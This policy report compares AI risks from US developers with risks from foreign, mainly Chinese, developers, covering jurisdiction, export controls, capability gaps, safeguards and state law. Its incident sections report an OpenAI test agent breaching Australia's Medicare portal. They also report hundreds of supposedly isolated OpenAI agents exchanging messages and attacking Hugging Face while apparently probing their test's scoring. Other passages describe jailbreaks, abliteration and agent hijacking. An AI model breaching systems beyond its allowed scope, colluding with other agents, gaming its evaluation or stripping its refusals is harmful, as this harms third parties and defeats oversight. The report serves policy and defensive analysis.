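# AI risks from US companies and AI risks from abroad: how national policy can address both

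## What counts as a domestic or a foreign AI risk?

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) products rely on a model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer sets these numbers by training the model on text and other data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The two countries control roughly 90% of the computing power for frontier development, according to a July 2026 analysis in the National Law Review. But people use the models almost everywhere, and a break-in, theft or fraud can harm people in a country that had no say in how the developer built or tested the model.

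A domestic AI risk is a risk from AI built by companies under a government's own jurisdiction, wherever the harm occurs. A foreign risk comes from AI built by companies under another government's jurisdiction. Risks are usually divided this way because a government can inspect, fine or stop a developer on its own soil, but it has weaker means against a developer abroad and often learns of problems there late.

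These definitions depend on the developer's country, not the nationality of the attacker or victim. For the United States, a Chinese spy's misuse of an American chatbot is a domestic risk, and an American teenager's misuse of a downloaded Chinese model is a foreign one. The developer's country matters because the developer decides what the model can do and who gets it, so the developer's government has the earliest chance to prevent harm.

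### Four facts about any case

An AI risk is classed as domestic or foreign by where the developer built the model. What a government can do about the risk also depends on whose computers run the model and in which country, who uses the model, and where the harm occurs.

Where a model runs depends largely on how its developer releases it. Users reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Every request passes through machines under the company's control, so the company can monitor use and withdraw access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compares using a closed model to going to a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. Edelman also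 notes that some developers who call a model open do not publish its training data, so a downloader can run and alter the model but not recreate it from scratch.

The leading US models are closed and the leading Chinese ones have mostly been open-weight, but this is a commercial choice that companies can reverse. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported in November 2026 that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights.

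A downloaded model can also run outside the country where it was developed. In congressional testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) says that major US companies run Chinese models on their own servers to avoid sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet, the leading US developers. These companies need not send their data to China either, but even on a US server, the weights retain whatever the foreign developer's training put into them. Lohn cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek writes more vulnerable code when users tell it that they work for Tibetans or Uighurs.

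Even the first fact can involve two countries, because developers often take an open-weight model and train it further. The National Law Review gives the example of K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Emirati developer answers to its own government for what it added, but it did not decide what went into the base model.

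### Three cases

The table sets out three cases from Washington's point of view. The first two follow real events; the third is a composite.

| | A US company's agent enters a foreign government's system | A foreign group misuses a US model | A criminal runs a Chinese open-weight model on a US server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer built it | United States | United States | China |
| Where it runs | The developer's own systems | The developer's service | A rented server in the United States |
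| Who uses it | The developer, in a test | A group abroad | The criminal, from anywhere |
| Where the harm falls | Abroad | Abroad or in the United States | Abroad or in the United States |
| Label in Washington | Domestic risk | Domestic risk | Foreign risk |
| Who can stop it in time | The developer, the US government | The developer, the US government | Beijing before release; afterwards the server's owner or US police, if they notice |

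An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. The main example of the first case is from June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so it was both developer and user. The US government had authority over the company before, during and after the test, whether or not it used that authority.

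Australia could act only after such an event, but its criminal law does cover it. Section 15.1 of the Criminal Code extends certain offences to conduct wholly outside the country if a result of that conduct occurs in Australia, though the law of the place where the conduct happened may supply a defence (Attorney-General's Department, *15.1 Extended Geographical Jurisdiction Category A*). *Extradition and Cyber Crime*, a guide by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis, adds that this extension applies to all the computer offences in part 10.7 of the Code. It also questions whether Australia can, in practice, bring an overseas hacker to trial.

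In the Medicare case, the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI says the breach was unintentional, which makes it harder to say who committed an offence. A review by Australian agencies has suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The government learned of the breach from OpenAI, whose chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to give such notice, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after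 OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to attend the hearing and sent the strategy officer in his place, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

A state's regulatory reach is the set of companies and actions that its law covers and that it can compel in practice. Australia had a good case that its law applied, but little power to enforce it.

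In the second case, a user abroad misuses a US company's model. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, told Bloomberg reporters that a hacking group it calls Slime22 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. NDTV published the report as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Police in Taipei and Washington have little prospect of arresting people in China, but Anthropic can see the requests and close the account while the attack is still going on.

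The US government can also order a developer to cut off users. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in an unpublished letter that it needed export licences before any foreign person could use its two newest models. The National Law Review reports that access to one returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, while the other stayed limited to approved US institutions. Such an order shuts out lawful users abroad as well as hackers.

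Control over a closed model depends on the company's ability to recognise misuse. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with a different purpose. Dividing the work this way can make any single request look innocent. Safeguards still seem to make misuse harder. TeamT5's chief analyst told NDTV's source that Western models are highly sought-after but take much more effort to bypass, so Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek. This is one security firm's judgement, and its researchers could not always tell which model a group had used.

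That preference leads to the third case, in which the criminal downloads the weights, rents a server in the United States and modifies the model for their own purposes. The Chinese developer receives no requests, has no account to close and may never learn of the misuse. The Chinese government, unlike the US government, could have intervened before the release. But because the server is on US soil, US courts can order its owner to hand over records or shut it down. If the criminal is in the United States, the police can make an arrest. These measures depend on someone noticing the misuse, and the criminal can load another copy onto a server elsewhere.

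Withdrawing attack software achieves little once copies exist. ARTEX is an open-source program that connects a model to hacking tools. Its author withdrew the code in October 2026 because of misuse, but copies still circulate, and a China-linked group ran it mainly on DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. DeepSeek can close the account of a group that buys access from the company, but it can't cut off a group that runs a downloaded copy of the model. So the label "foreign" is a poor guide to what police can do after the fact. US police would have a machine to seize in the third case, while the Australian police had none in the first.

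### From chips to harm: the stages of intervention

A state can step in at five stages: chips, training, release, use and harm.

Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, most of them designed by the US company Nvidia. Controls on these chips can affect models that do not exist yet, but for the same reason they cannot separate dangerous projects from harmless ones. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain US licences. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, the rule is meant to keep China and other adversaries from using offshore computing power that runs on American chips.

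During training, a government can require a domestic developer to protect its model against theft and to contain its tests. If the developer is abroad, the government can attach conditions to hardware sales. According to the National Law Review, when the US Commerce Department opened case-by-case sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, it required recipients that were cloud companies to promise not to transfer model weights trained on those chips.

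Release matters most for open-weight models, because afterward neither the developer nor its government can change the copies in circulation. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent, another Chinese developer, reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The developer of a closed model can also act while the model is in use, by checking identities, watching for abuse and cutting off accounts. Once harm has occurred, the remaining tools are criminal law, compensation, and duties to report and repair.

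The stages do not always come in this order. The Medicare agent did its damage before OpenAI had released the model, so safety checks required only at release would have come too late.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Apart from ordinary criminal law, which follows the culprit or the place of the harm, states have three handles on AI companies.

Home jurisdiction is a country's authority over a company because the company is based or operates there. It applies at every stage from training onwards and is the strongest of the three. For example, one department's June letter to Anthropic changed what people all over the world could use.

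Market jurisdiction rests on a company's wish to sell in a country. A state without a frontier developer of its own can still require anyone who offers a model to its residents to accept independent tests, report incidents or pay penalties. Australia plans duties of this sort, with legislation due in parliament in 2027. China uses its control over market access more bluntly, blocking US AI services with its national internet filter, the Great Firewall. The final sanction is exclusion from the market, which deters a company with local customers to lose but has much less effect on a developer that puts weights on the internet and sells nothing in the country. Market jurisdiction also gives a state no direct way to stop a test in San Francisco that strays into a server in Canberra. The Australian government appears to see this weakness and is in effect trying to acquire some home jurisdiction.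 Information Age reports that it is encouraging AI companies to train models in Australia because it believes this would give its authorities more "access and influence".

The third kind is jurisdiction over controlled inputs. A state that makes something indispensable can attach conditions that still apply once it is abroad. It usually does this through export controls, which require a government licence before goods, technology or access to them goes to foreign persons or places. US rules can also cover what is made with those inputs. In a January 2025 regulation, the United States claimed authority over the weights of advanced closed models trained anywhere in the world, if the training took place in facilities built around US-origin AI chips. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation, but the National Law Review found that the text was still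 in the federal code as of July 2026.

This lever works only while others need the input and cannot get it another way. Lohn told a congressional commission in April 2026 that smugglers were moving chips into China and that China had not yet bought any of the chips Washington had newly allowed. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, argues that the chip controls slow Chinese developers in the near term but also give Beijing a reason to build its own supply chain, which would weaken the lever over time.

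### Foreign to whom?

For the US government, OpenAI's models are a domestic risk and DeepSeek's are a foreign one, but for Australia or the European Union both are foreign. The two companies' models may not be equally dangerous, and a government may trust the US far more than China, or the reverse. Still, for most governments almost every risk from frontier models is foreign, and they lack the jurisdiction over developers that Americans take for granted when they debate AI policy.

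Countries that import AI also face a risk that domestic AI does not pose: the developer's government may cut them off. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". European officials have told Edelman that they have similar fears about American services, and that they separately worry about hidden security flaws in Chinese ones. The French government may therefore see an American export control as a foreign risk, even when it lowers a foreign risk for the United States.

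### When work on one risk changes the other

In the United States, the same institutions deal with both domestic and foreign AI risks, and they have limited staff, time and political capital. The Commerce Department houses both the office that licenses chip exports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Lohn describes the export office as underfunded and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, as short of staff after layoffs.

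Concern about a foreign risk can weaken action on a domestic one. In September 2026, President Trump played down the need for checks on AI development because he worried about ceding America's edge over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two months later, at a summit in Shenzhen, he rejected regulation that would "stifle" the technology, days after his Commerce Department had tightened the rules on chips abroad. Business Standard reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports the word as "globalist", which would leave more room for rules at home. Edelman doubts that rivalry with China drives most US policy and calls talk of a race closer to an after-the-fact rationalisation. If he is right, a smaller threat from China would not by itself lead to stricter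 rules for US companies.

Domestic rules may raise foreign risk. If strict duties or sudden cut-offs make US models more expensive or less reliable, customers may switch to models that the US government cannot supervise. Regulatory leakage is the movement of risky activity or market share to places with weaker rules. The National Law Review lists price and freedom from an American off switch among the attractions of Chinese models. This is a reason to expect some leakage, but it doesn't show how much occurs.

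Some measures lower both risks. Security requirements that prevent the theft of a US developer's model weights protect the public from misuse of a stolen model and deny a foreign rival the benefit of American research. Lohn therefore urges Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before it grants them public support such as financing or regulatory relief.

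## Where do the most serious AI risks come from now?

US companies build the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies build the most capable models that anyone can download. An accident or theft at a US developer can therefore involve abilities that no other country has matched. A Chinese release makes weaker abilities permanently available to everyone. Which is more dangerous depends largely on how much more capable the US models are and how well the safeguards on both groups of models work.

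### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index of general AI capability. Every model to lead that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and this capability gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

Newer models fit this pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also gives recent scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models across many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of that 18-point gap comes from tests Artificial Analysis had just added, on which Chinese models do somewhat worse.

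Government testers at CAISI have examined three Chinese open-weight models in more detail: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then puts abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A 400-point gain would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 91%. The lag in months is the distance in time between the trend lines for the leading US and Chinese models.

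CAISI (2026) used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 800 points, give or take 28, against 1,260 for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of success on a given task. The gap varied widely between benchmarks, or standard tests. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The scores were 44% and 78% on moving software from one programming language to another, and 32% and 71% on a set of hacking exercises, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only part of the set.

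The lag was shorter in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Its overall performance was about equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its performance on cyber tasks was about equal to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI also compared it with three stronger US models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. All four scored 95% or more on school-competition mathematics. On the software-moving test, which CAISI has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%, with margins of error of about 4.5 and 2.5 points respectively.

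CAISI assessed Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. The assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) covered only cyber abilities and used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, presents 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The highest stage lets an attacker run any code on the target. The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The table combines the agencies' results with figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a news report on the assessment.

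| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the highest stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

These figures are preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and its hosting setup limited the tests the agencies could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than for other models. Small differences on that benchmark mean little, since GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's own assessment a few weeks earlier. The choice of US model affects the comparison much more. In that earlier assessment, Opus 4.8 scored 38%, not far above Kimi K3's later result, while Mythos Preview scored 57%.

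Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest US models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. TechInformed points out that one success does not show how reliably Kimi K3 could attack real corporate networks. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights.

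In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

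This delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But the length of the delay may change. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute warns that its estimate does not predict when open models will match them. Kimi K3 did not reach the highest stage on any of the 41 flaws, which suggests that three months were not enough for open models to match them.

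### Why the estimates differ

Some reports put China much closer to the US. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek report published in Spanish by El Financiero, describes Kimi K3 as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost.

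These claims can be compatible with a lag of several months. A percentage compares scores at one moment, and on easy tests every good model scores close to 100%. Businessweek asked seven US and Chinese models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most scored 100% on functional accuracy. The work cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. These results are useful to a business choosing a supplier, but a task that most of the models complete can't show which is the most capable.

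Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures imply that V4 Pro trailed US models by about two months, while CAISI measured a gap of eight. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. It also notes that the gap can look larger than it is when testers use outside hosting companies that run an open model badly. CAISI avoided that problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running both on servers it controlled.

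The gap between open and closed models can also be confused with the gap between Chinese and US models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure covers a shorter period than Epoch's seven-month average, and it groups models by how developers release them rather than by country. OpenAI has published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as a service. The margins of error are also large. Epoch's confidence intervals for two models released in April 2026 overlap, with Kimi K2.6 at 148 to 159 points and GPT-5.5 at 155 to 166.

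These estimates all count from the day of release, which may understate the US lead. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds two months to the US lead. That figure is the author's personal estimate, but OpenAI does use models before releasing them. Its agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, for example, ran on an unreleased model.

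It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. UK AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025. Tom's Hardware, however, contrasts a September estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, with a projection that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips and to the outputs of US models. The gap probably also differs by skill. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mainly on answers from Anthropic's models, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. That could explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on cyber ones.

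The independent tests indicate that leading Chinese models generally trail the US frontier by about six to eight months, and sometimes by less in cyber tasks. None of them shows a Chinese model ahead, so the claim that the most capable systems are American is well supported.

### Who has the computing power?

The US lead over China is much larger in computing power than in test scores. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the top US developers can use about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, even counting the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio, but for the two countries as a whole.

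The National Law Review estimates that the United States and China together control 90% of the computing power for frontier development. At a ratio of 16 to one, the US share would be about 85% and China's about 5%. This calculation is rough because it assumes that both estimates count the same machines, which they may not.

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI outspent them by even more.

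An advantage in computing power gives a modest lead in time, because each step in capability requires a multiple of the computing power that the last one did. The Institute for Progress calculates that a sixteenfold advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. The lead is shorter in practice, which the institute attributes largely to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

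China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power stations cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory. She thinks Americans often treat China's resources as if they were already capabilities. In her view, this helps to explain why many people in Washington believe China is about to catch up, although measurements have consistently placed it behind.

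Computing power also affects risk directly, because developers use it to run agents as well as to train models. Companies with more of it can run larger tests with more agents at once. Most opportunities for a large accident of this kind are therefore likely to arise at companies under US jurisdiction.

### What safeguards achieve

A developer can protect a model in two main ways. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines certain requests. System-level safeguards operate around the model, where the company monitors accounts and uses programs called classifiers to screen requests and answers.

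In the capability tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the agencies ran the US closed models without their system-level safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The US scores therefore indicate what the models could do for their developers, approved testers or a thief with a copy of the weights. The public versions have the safeguards switched on, so an ordinary customer gets less help with an attack. A criminal using an open-weight model can have everything the testers had, so Kimi K3 may be more useful to that criminal than a US model with twice its score. This would fit TeamT5's observation that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek to Western models.

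Price may also matter, because an attacker with a cheap model can afford many failed attempts. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

CAISI tested safeguards separately, with the US models' protections left on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers added a public jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals). But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which look like technical work and have no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, though CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct.

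The assessment also covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. None of the publicly known attacks in the test succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed models.

Earlier Chinese models did worse. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model had answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions. The tests of GLM-5.2 used different requests and attacks, so the figures do not measure how much Chinese models have improved.

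CAISI is not neutral in this dispute. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used CAISI's 2025 results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But UK AISI, which answers to another government, also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily overcame the refusals.

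Better refusal training would help only up to a point. Refusals depend on the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can alter them, either by training the model further or by "abliteration", an edit that removes the refusal behaviour. System-level safeguards are not included in the download. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse, because they measure only what someone can obtain by prompting the unmodified model.

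A responsible company can add its own filters when it runs an open-weight model, but criminals are unlikely to do so or to respect the model's licence. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have all adopted Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence requires some businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

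The least guarded of the highly capable models are now Chinese, mainly because their developers publish the weights. US open-weight models have the same weakness. Inkling 2 Mini, from the US company Thinking Machines, scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as a small Qwen model and less than half as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a US company published the weights of a frontier model, it would be the most dangerous unguarded model. The Chinese company Alibaba can keep safeguards around its Qwen 4 model because the model is closed.

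### What has already gone wrong

Filters on customers' requests do little to prevent accidents during a developer's own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they attacked Hugging Face, the US company from whose site CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

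The Decoder wrote at the time that Hugging Face had fended off the attack with considerable effort, but METR's later account describes a successful break-in. Open-weight models, which are the hardest to control, helped Hugging Face defend itself against agents from a closed developer.

The Medicare breach had happened a month earlier. In both cases a US company's agents reached a real system without a criminal directing them. El Financiero reports that the US developers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supported some form of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI behaved unpredictably.

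Deliberate misuse of US models is a separate problem. Anthropic says a Chinese state-backed group used the company's Claude model in an espionage campaign in 2025.

The public record may exaggerate the difference between the two countries' developers, because much of it comes from the US companies. Anthropic published the account of the espionage campaign, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. By contrast, Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage. A victim can detect an attack on its own but may need the developer's help to identify its source.

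There is some evidence that Chinese developers disclose less. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards. If a company does not publish such tests, a lack of reported accidents is weak evidence that its work is safe.

Disclosure is probably only part of the explanation. US developers have far more computing power to run agents, and their best models get much further in simulated attacks, so they would probably have more accidents of this kind even if every company reported equally. By contrast, misuse of downloaded Chinese models becomes known mainly when victims or security firms investigate, as they did with the ARTEX attacks. A count of known incidents by country therefore cannot show whose models are more dangerous.

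It is also unclear whether American systems are the least understood. OpenAI took about a week to link its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that even the developer knew little about what they were doing. Outsiders know even less about models that companies use internally for months before release. But CAISI has tested US models on a wide range of tasks and with their outer safeguards removed, while the overall estimate for Kimi K3 depended on one benchmark. Outside researchers can now study Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot, because the company has published the weights, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased US model.

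## What can US authorities require of US developers?

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. As of December 2026, US developers' legal duties come mainly from a few states. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements and general laws, and in June it issued an export order that took two American models offline worldwide.

### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a company-wide safety plan, known as a frontier AI framework. The plan explains how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights, and responds to incidents. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes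 catastrophic risks as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Because the developer writes the plan, the law mainly tests whether a company keeps its own promises, even if they are inadequate. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue even for a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold.

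New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety measure, SB 315, shortly before June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that judge whether a developer has its risks under control. The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply regardless of a developer's nationality, though a state would find the laws harder to enforce abroad.

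The Trump administration has tried to hold back state AI laws without an act of Congress. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws and threatened to withhold broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. He presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Two months later, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI safety bill in the state. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

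In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sought comments on a policy statement about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The FTC proposed that existing federal regulation already preempts conflicting parts of laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the FTC has no such power. It is unclear whether the courts will agree, but pressure can lead states to change their laws without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued, and EPIC says the new version dropped important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

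### Federal requests and promises

On June 2, 2026, the president issued an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before they deploy frontier models. In August the administration followed it with a framework for voluntary testing, which covers closed models but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The administration did not publish the framework's text, so outsiders cannot check what the testers look for or what happens when a model does badly.

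On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

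The FTC has legal powers over US AI developers. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official confirmed on September 30 that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, so the commission could act against a company that publicly promises a safety measure and doesn't carry it out. This may give voluntary promises some legal force, but a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

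### How an export order became a recall

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June 12 letter that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The licence requirement applied even to foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that another US company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Bypassing them reportedly gave access to the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

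The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice. A network address may show which country a customer is in, but not the customer's nationality. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone the same day.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5.

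The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The withdrawal should have ended the licence requirement for both models, but the National Law Review reported in July that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions. Anthropic may have kept the limit voluntarily or by agreement with the government, in which case it no longer depended on the June 12 letter.

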